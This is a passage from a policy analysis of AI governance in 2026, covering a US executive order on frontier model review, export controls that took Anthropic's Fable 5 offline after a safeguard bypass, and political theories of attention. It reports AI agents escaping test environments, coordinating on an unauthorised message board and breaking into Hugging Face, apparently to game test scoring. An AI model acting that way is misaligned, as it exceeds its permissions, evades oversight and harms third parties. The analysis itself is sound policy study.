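The president probably could not have created such a licence alone. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, explained in a Lawfare interview why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make developers submit models for vetting. Even Biden, who stretched a Korean War statute to cover AI, used it only to demand information. Without a new law, the administration could do little more than ask developers to submit their models voluntarily.

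On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, Lawfare reported. Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

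Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Mitchell describes the order as narrower than the version Trump had postponed, but Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) found the two similar. The May draft was already voluntary, so the administration had dropped the idea of FDA-style approval before the cancelled ceremony.

### What makes a model "covered"

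The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber skills and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order specifies that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

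The definition is based on what a model can do, which avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. But a developer cannot test its own model against a classified benchmark, so it has to ask whether the model is covered. The benchmark also measures only cyber skills, so a model that could coach an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISI, the federal testing centre, does look for biological risks, but under separate agreements with companies.

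Much of the order concerns defence against AI-assisted attacks. Trump gave the Treasury and two security agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and check software flaws and distribute fixes. He also told the Homeland Security Department to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures could protect people whichever model an attacker uses, including a foreign or downloadable one that no American official has reviewed.

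Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. On 4 August White House staff explained the finished framework to companies but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, and that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that officials encouraged companies to share covered models as close to public release as possible, which would leave little time to fix any serious problem testers found.

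The framework excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release. The review works by delaying a release and choosing its first users. Both steps would work on open models before publication, but neither helps once anyone can download the weights, which is a practical reason to treat these models differently. Excluding them still leaves a significant gap, because the best open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber skills, as AISI found. A day after the exclusion became known, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration might reverse it.

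Companies outside the meetings did not know the rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that American allies did not know them either. Smaller laboratories complained, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request. He argued that the agencies behind the framework have no executive privilege and that their final decisions are "textbook public records".

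### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and eight weeks before the framework was ready, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and that none found a method that defeated them across a wide range of tasks.

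On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The order came three days after the release. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned clients that software that calls the models automatically could stop working too, even if all its users were American.

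The reported trigger was a finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Sacks, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and imposed the controls only after it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

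Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. It also says every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it by running the same prompts on rival products.

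A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had made the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. The government has not published it. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a hole, so the two statements are compatible, but they make it harder to see why the hole justified a worldwide shutdown.

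### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department normally controls exports through public lists of goods and destinations. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain transactions now need a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment a new rule requires. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

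Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The regulation Commerce cited seemed a poor fit, because it covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while Commerce had restricted almost every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce had also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

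A deeper objection is that using a chatbot may not be an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology itself is released. Fable users receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code. In 2016 the same bureau explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

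Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that an engineer can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under this rule.

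Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, wrote that the legal basis was plausible. The regulations define technology broadly enough that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for building a hacking tool, might count as controlled information. But the letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models and their answers are informational materials. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

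The critics have the stronger legal argument, at least for ordinary users. An order controlling the weights would have had a firmer legal basis, but Anthropic never sends weights to its customers. Such an order would mainly have shut out the company's foreign researchers, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the flaw.

### The terms of the return

Commerce allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic disabled it. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

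In a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, computing power for government research, and staff to work with government testers. The June order had made such access voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had asked whether the government might use its reviews to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. The government got concessions of this kind through the export letter, before the review existed.

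Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first criterion. With such a scale, both sides could have known in advance whether the finding justified a recall, though companies scoring their own failures have reason to understate them.

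When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models in June, it limited them to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and it opened them to the public on 9 July, according to Coleman. No statute required the limit, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its newest products and had good reason to agree, so its compliance may have been less voluntary than it seems. The request was still the least disruptive government action of the year, since no customer lost a product already in use.

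### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two days after GPT-5.6 became public, OpenAI's agents began an attack that no one had asked for while the company was testing their hacking skills in an environment that should have been isolated. They got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which detected and contained them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July.

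METR, which OpenAI brought in alongside Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. That motive is less alarming than a plan to cause harm, but it means an ordinary incentive to do well on a test was enough to lead to a real attack.

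Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. In early August, Coleman reported that Meta's frontier model and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped their test environments. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. One case involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and Australia held a hearing.

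Officials had far fewer legal powers they could use than in June. The new framework covered models about to be released, but these agents were running in a developer's own test. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and in this case nobody had received any. The June order also told prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but that description fits a criminal gang much better than a company whose agents broke in against its wishes. California found that the attack fell outside the reporting duty in SB 53.

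Legislators reacted first. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Yona in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and place duties on certain developers of frontier models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) says the bill aims to give the government a way to shut down AI models. The FRONTIER Act, with its emergency power for the Commerce Secretary, also reached the House on 23 July. Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

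### Inquiries and a task force

In the second week of September, about seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the company over the break-in. By then the European Commission had sent its first requests for information. A senator can make facts public through an inquiry but can't order a company to change its tests.

The Federal Trade Commission could go further, because it can sue companies for deceiving the public. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it can't simply count as a response to the attack, though the attack may have given investigators more to ask about.

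Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after six companies signed the White House Accord. Jay Clayton leads it. He became director of national intelligence in August and ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, during Trump's first term, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, more than six months after OpenAI admitted the attack.

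The force's charter, described in the Wall Street Journal and summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, tells it to examine how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, the weakness that Hugging Face exposed. But the force is to recommend improvements "under existing authorities" and to treat industry as the main manager of risk. Clayton's team would therefore have to go beyond its instructions to recommend a mandatory reporting law. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high".

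The administration can defend this approach by arguing that the companies understand their systems best. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that "the people at the labs" must accept responsibility. The summer's escapes weaken the administration's argument, because they happened inside the labs, sometimes without the labs' knowledge. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the task force, so he oversees an investigation of the companies while helping to lead a body that expects them to manage the risks.

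The new Congress may ask harder questions. Incoming Democratic leaders have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their oversight agenda, according to Lau and colleagues. In November, a bipartisan group of House members, led by Moran and others, formed a caucus to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise colleagues on how to respond. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders opposed one because it would take work from their committees.

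### Days, not years

| Alarm | What officials knew | Response | Power used | Days | In force in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | It could find and exploit unknown software flaws | Executive Order 14409, 2 June | President's authority over agencies | 33–62 | Voluntary, unpublished review |
| Fable 5, released 9 June | Amazon had bypassed its safeguards | Export-control letter, 12 June | Export regulations | 3 | Withdrawn 30 June |
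| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI was about to release it | Request for a limited preview | None | Before public release | Nothing |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI's admission on 21 July | Agents had escaped a test and attacked a company | Kill Switch bill, 23 July | Legislation | 2 | Not passed |
| | | Senate inquiry, September | Congressional oversight | About 50 | Inquiry, without power to order changes |
| | | Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | President's authority over agencies | 75 | Report due about 1 February 2027 |

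This episode is good evidence that governments can move fast enough. The EU gained the power to withdraw a model 1,341 days after ChatGPT's release, whereas the Commerce Department removed one from the world market in a few hours, under a president who had campaigned against AI regulation. Officials could move that quickly because the statute already existed and the procedure required neither public comment nor formal approval from other departments. They reversed the decision within three weeks, so a mistake did less lasting damage than a bad law would have.

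The same features make the episode a poor model. Commerce acted without consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments. Kessler told the committee that such letters do not require the review that a licence application does. Developers had no published test for what would count as a dangerous bypass, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific reasons. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost every new release, because testers can find some narrow bypass in any model.

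The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Nobody has shown that officials meant to punish the company, but a written standard would have let outsiders judge. The lack of one also hurts the government, because even a justified recall could look like a vendetta. Researchers may also hesitate to tell officials about weaknesses they find, because hundreds of millions of people lost a product within days of Amazon's researchers finding one.

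Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted a law under which officials could block unsafe releases through a process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thinks Congress has to set the standards if the government intends to switch models on and off. Kessler told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

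That warning is the most lasting effect of the export letter. It gives companies a reason to join the voluntary review, which might otherwise attract only those with nothing to hide, but it also makes the word "voluntary" misleading. Anthropic could not have joined the review in June because the framework did not exist yet. The threat would be weak against a company prepared to go to court, because its legal basis is doubtful.

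June and July therefore support different conclusions about how quickly officials can act. They could act within days against a product that foreigners used because an old law could be stretched to cover it. They had no comparable power over an unsafe test inside an American company, although that was the alarm in which an AI system attacked someone. By early December no federal rule required a developer to contain its agents during testing or to report an escape.

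## Why attention and policy rose, fell and rose again

Governments' interest in the severe risks of AI peaked in autumn 2023, sank in early 2025 and returned in spring 2026, although models improved throughout. Two theories from political science are relevant to such swings. The issue-attention cycle concerns why the public loses interest in unsolved problems. Securitization concerns how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting an issue as a threat to survival.

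### Dating the rise and fall

Alarm grew quickly in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI that autumn. The peak came between 30 October and 2 November, when Biden signed his executive order on AI and 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England.

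The low point came in the first weeks of 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to one of OpenAI's best, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. In February the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and the European Commission dropped its proposal to make it easier to sue AI companies. Interest returned in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and grew when AI agents escaped from their tests that summer.

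Broader measures of attention do not show the same dip. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 counted 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21%. The previous edition gave 2,175 for 2023, so figures from different editions are not comparable. The index also counts a speech demanding subsidies for AI the same as one demanding safety rules.

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned. That share was 52% in August 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. In spring 2025, near the low point of official interest, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. People can hold such views without thinking about AI often, so the polls are a better measure of concern than of attention.

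Lawmaking did not slow down in 2025 either. The EU's duties for model developers began to apply, California and New York enacted frontier AI laws, and the US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. Legislators had begun most of this work during the alarm of 2023 and 2024. The decline in 2025 was therefore mainly in national leaders' interest, above all in Washington, and in what they were willing to promise each other.

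### From safety to action to impact

The AI summits that began at Bletchley changed theme as they moved between countries. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

| Summit | Main promises | Who endorsed them | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, including possible "catastrophic" harm | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | No major power |
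| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: pursue safety, innovation and inclusion together. Ministers: propose thresholds for severe risks | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Cooperate voluntarily on access to AI, skills, energy use and trustworthy systems | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No major power |

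Ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals for risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. Britain and the United States refused to sign it for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned Europe against excessive regulation.

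More countries signed the summit declarations as the promises about severe risks became weaker. France changed the subject because it wanted investment, and India did so because it spoke for countries more worried about lacking access to advanced AI than about the risks of frontier models. But the summits were the only regular meetings at which heads of government discussed catastrophic risks, and no other forum replaced them.

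Even the early agreements hid differences in what governments meant by "safety". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words tend to occur within 15 words of each other in official texts from the EU, the United States and China. "Safety" was most closely linked with "health" in the EU's texts, as in product regulation, and with "robustness", an engineering term, in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely linked with "stability". China and the United States could therefore sign the same declaration at Bletchley while thinking of different problems. The American texts include Biden's revoked order, so the result for the United States partly reflects a policy that no longer exists.

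### Downs's five stages

The economist Anthony Downs, in *Up and down with ecology* (1972), argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even if it remains serious. He thought interest usually passes through five stages, and the history of frontier AI fits them fairly well up to 2025.

| Stage | Downs's account | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Some experts are alarmed, but most people are not | Before November 2022 |
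| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | Dramatic events frighten the public, and leaders claim they can solve the problem soon | 2023: open letters, Biden's order, Bletchley |
| Realising the cost | People learn that a solution needs money and sacrifices | 2024: the fight over SB 1047 in California, and European fears of falling behind |
| Gradual decline of interest | People become discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored, and a newer issue replaces it | Early 2025: the American repeal and the Paris summit |
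| Post-problem | Attention is low, with occasional revivals, but the new institutions mostly survive | Testing institutes continue under new names, and interest revives in 2026 |

Schumer's forums illustrate the shift from enthusiasm to concern about cost. They ended in a May 2024 roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and left safety rules to Senate committees, which did not produce a law.

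Downs thought that problems go through the cycle if they have three characteristics to some degree: they hurt a minority much more than most people, they result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting or have stopped being so. Frontier AI has the first two characteristics. Hardly anyone has yet suffered severe harm from it, and hundreds of millions of people use the products. But AI does not become boring the way smog or bad public transport does, because companies release a more capable model every few months.

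Another difference is more important. Downs wrote that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. The danger from AI was smaller when leaders first became alarmed, and it grew while they were losing interest. METR's time horizons grew at least 16-fold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the month of the Paris summit, and Mythos Preview, released 14 months later. A problem that grows while people ignore it is likely to alarm them again, whatever the public's mood.

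Downs allowed for occasional revivals of interest, so the 2026 revival is consistent with his theory. It is only weak evidence for the theory, though, because almost any history would fit a pattern in which attention fades and sometimes returns. His claim about institutions is easier to test. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) examined 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In the policy areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterwards.

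Peters and Hogwood also distinguished between keeping an organisation, replacing it with another that does similar work, and ending it without a replacement. They found that replacement was the usual form of activity after a peak. The American and British testing institutes fit this pattern, since both have new names and narrower official remits. Biden's reporting duty ended without a replacement because it had no organisation or group of beneficiaries to defend it.

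Peters and Hogwood found two kinds of cycle, and both appear in the AI record. Some follow crises such as wars or energy shortages and depend on how long the crisis lasts. Others follow the priorities of whoever is in office. The American decline in 2025 came from a new president's priorities, while the rise in 2026 followed a crisis. The comparison is limited because Peters and Hogwood counted by decade, and everything since ChatGPT has happened within four years.

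### Security as a way of speaking

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treat security as something people create by speaking, much as a couple marry by saying "I do". A person with authority, the securitizing actor, declares that something with a claim to survival faces an existential threat. If the relevant audience accepts this, the actor can use emergency measures outside the normal rules. Until then, the declaration is only a "securitizing move". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) contrasts traffic with terrorism: traffic kills far more people each year, but only terrorism has been used to justify suspending civil rights.

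| Episode | Who spoke | What was under threat | Audience | Exceptional measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | The president | National security and the public, from weapons, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI | Agencies and developers | Reporting duty under a Korean War law |
| The race with China, 2025 | Trump, Vance and AI companies | America's lead in AI | Congress and allied governments | Removing rules and trying to override state laws |
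| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | National security, from foreign users of a model | One company, by private letter | A worldwide shutdown without public comment |

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) studied 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press. It separated threat-based language, which names an enemy and calls for urgent action, from risk-based language, which calls for precautions through ordinary regulation. Biden's order mostly used risk-based language, despite its legal basis. Technical organisations tended to describe AI as a danger to all humanity, which calls for cooperation between governments, whereas describing it as a danger to one nation encourages competition.

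In 2025 American leaders still talked about security but changed what they wanted to protect. The leaders at Bletchley had discussed harm to people everywhere, while Vance in Paris spoke of a contest between democratic and authoritarian countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found the same language throughout companies' submissions to the White House on its AI Action Plan, including those of Anthropic and Amazon, and argues that it turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival. People usually apply securitization theory to governments that take new powers, but it can also cover this case, where the exceptional measure was deregulation.

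The letter that took Fable 5 offline is the clearest use of emergency power, but no audience had accepted the threat beforehand. Officials acted in private and soon withdrew the controls. By the standard of the 1998 book, this was at most a securitizing move. Wæver's earlier essay, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, said that a security problem exists when elites declare that it does. By that standard, the letter would have succeeded as soon as it was sent. Wæver also warned that leaders can use this power for their own purposes, and that treating a problem as a security matter "is not always an improvement".

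Trump's order of September 2026 changed the meaning of "superintelligence" in federal documents without identifying any new threat. Researchers had used the word for AI far more capable than people, which campaigners in several countries wanted to ban. In federal documents it now means any AI, even a spam filter. According to STL.News (2026), Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. Until the law has a separate definition, officials who want to warn about superintelligence in the researchers' sense have no distinct word for it.

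### Whether "security" kept the institutes alive

Replacing "safety" with "standards" in its name probably helped the American institute survive. MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* attributed the new name to Republicans' aversion to the word "safety" and expected the work to change little. Renaming the institute was an easy way for a hostile administration to keep its testers. Britain's institute, which replaced "safety" with "security", was in much less danger because the Labour government supported it.

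Paulo Carvao, a technology policy researcher at Harvard, thought the American change went deeper and described it as a choice to put speed and global competitiveness ahead of long-term risks and public accountability (Carvao, 2025). The centre's later record partly supports both views, because it kept testing models but left out loss of control.

In Britain, Peter Kyle announced the AI Safety Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit. He also announced a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office (Maginative's *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks*). AI Now (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, objected that the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory would draw the British institute towards military uses of AI. But the British institute still studied loss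 of control, so its work narrowed less than its American counterpart's.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) identified a risk that a narrower remit could miss accidents. In English, "security" usually implies an enemy, while "safety" covers accidents too. The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident in this sense, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack. The export controls that American officials had used against Fable 5 did not help, since Congress wrote them with adversaries in mind. Changing the vocabulary alone would not have given officials the powers they lacked.

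### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, their first majority of governors since 2011. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

Most of the anger was about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed building them in their own communities. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting such projects, including a ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. These votes are better evidence than an exit poll because people were deciding the question itself, although the count includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage rather than data centres.

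Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by researchers who surveyed 1,000 adults in August, reports that 65% opposed having a data centre nearby, including 52% of Republicans. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. This does not prove that data centres changed anyone's vote, because people can also adopt the positions of candidates they already prefer.

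Exit polls have further limits. Voters can call several issues important, so "more than half" does not mean AI was the main one. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was largely a referendum on Trump and the economy, and that the cost of living was crucial for most young, Latino and female voters. Some polls also come from interested groups. Climate Power, which campaigns on climate policy, publicised a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres, but only among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

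Politicians are already acting on the broader interpretation. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped Democrats in key races. Uuk notes that Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with the new Congress, though she expected it to take time. Downs wrote that parts of a faded problem can become attached to another problem that later dominates politics. Frontier safety may now benefit in this way from public anger about water, noise and electricity prices. But legislators can satisfy that anger by restricting data centres, without requiring any testing of models.

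### Simpler explanations

A change of government explains the American decline in 2025 better than either theory, since Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order and did so on his first day. It does not explain why Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024 on a promise of binding rules, still had no bill in 2026, or why Trump himself began asking for early access to models.

Lobbying can explain why rules were mild more easily than why interest fell and then returned. Technology companies got SB 53 weakened, and Trump reportedly heard from industry leaders before he postponed his order on frontier models in May 2026. But companies lobbied throughout the period, including in 2023, when several of them asked for regulation.

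Competition with China was also constant, although DeepSeek's R1 made it far more visible in January 2025. Fear of falling behind gave leaders a reason to drop rules that might slow American companies. By 2026 the rivalry had become a reason for the two countries to talk as well, and Trump and Xi agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents.

Mythos is the most likely cause of the renewed American attention and policy, because the president, the leading companies and the foreign rival stayed the same between January 2025 and June 2026, while the models became far more capable. The comparison is imperfect, since David Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser and the midterms were approaching. But Trump's June order also points to Mythos, because it dealt mainly with software flaws and models' hacking skills, which had alarmed officials that spring. If he had been responding mainly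 to voters, the order would probably have been about data centres.

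## What the record implies about future responses

By December 2026 frontier AI had not caused a disaster on the scale the laws describe. Governments had dealt with models that could break into networks and with agents that did so, but not with mass deaths or a lasting loss of control. Any prediction of how they would handle something that serious depends on which parts of their record one expects them to repeat.

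### Scores on the six tests

The table scores each government against the strict pass marks, which suit someone who thinks the risk is large. "Good" means that a government meets most of the mark, "fair" some of it, and "poor" little or none. "Disputed" means that informed people disagree about the score.

| Test | European Union | US federal government | US states | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
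| Speed | Poor: duties took 32 months, fines 44 | Fair (disputed): a recall in 3 days, but no statute in 4 years | Fair: first law in force after 37 months | Fair: an institute in 11 months, no law after 48 | Good: rules in under 9 months |
| Coverage | Good (disputed): all developers selling in Europe, but perhaps not laboratory tests | Poor: voluntary review of closed models only | Fair: includes internal use, but missed the Hugging Face break-in | Fair: most Western frontier models, if companies agree | Poor: public services, and mainly their content |
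| Binding force | Fair (disputed): fines and withdrawal, neither yet used | Poor (disputed): no standing duties, but the Fable 5 letter stopped a product | Poor: maximum penalties of $1 million to $3 million in California and New York | Poor: no duties on developers | Good on content: officials can hold back a launch |
| Capacity | Fair: 72 people in compliance and safety, no evaluation announced | Poor: $10 million a year and no permanent director | Poor: no state tests models itself | Good: more than 100 technical staff | Unclear: many filings processed, no set tests for severe harms |
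| Durability | Good: only a new EU law can repeal it | Poor: Biden's order lasted 448 days | Fair (disputed): statutes, but Congress could override them | Fair: AISI survived a change of government without a law behind it | Good: in force since 2023 |
| Proportion | Good (disputed): heavy duties only for the largest models | Poor: no duties, then a worldwide shutdown over one bypass | Fair (disputed): cheap for companies, but leaves out audits in two of three states | Poor: ministers have put off even cheap reporting duties | Poor: strict on speech, lax on weapons |

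Someone who thinks the risk is small would rank the governments in nearly the reverse order. The US federal government would pass most of the tests, and its worst mistake would be the shutdown of Fable 5.

The EU AI Act's coverage of incidents is less certain than its list of duties suggests. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the AI law research institute LawAI, argues that the Act's wording might not have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage. The Commission tried to fix this mismatch in its guidelines, but courts don't have to follow them.

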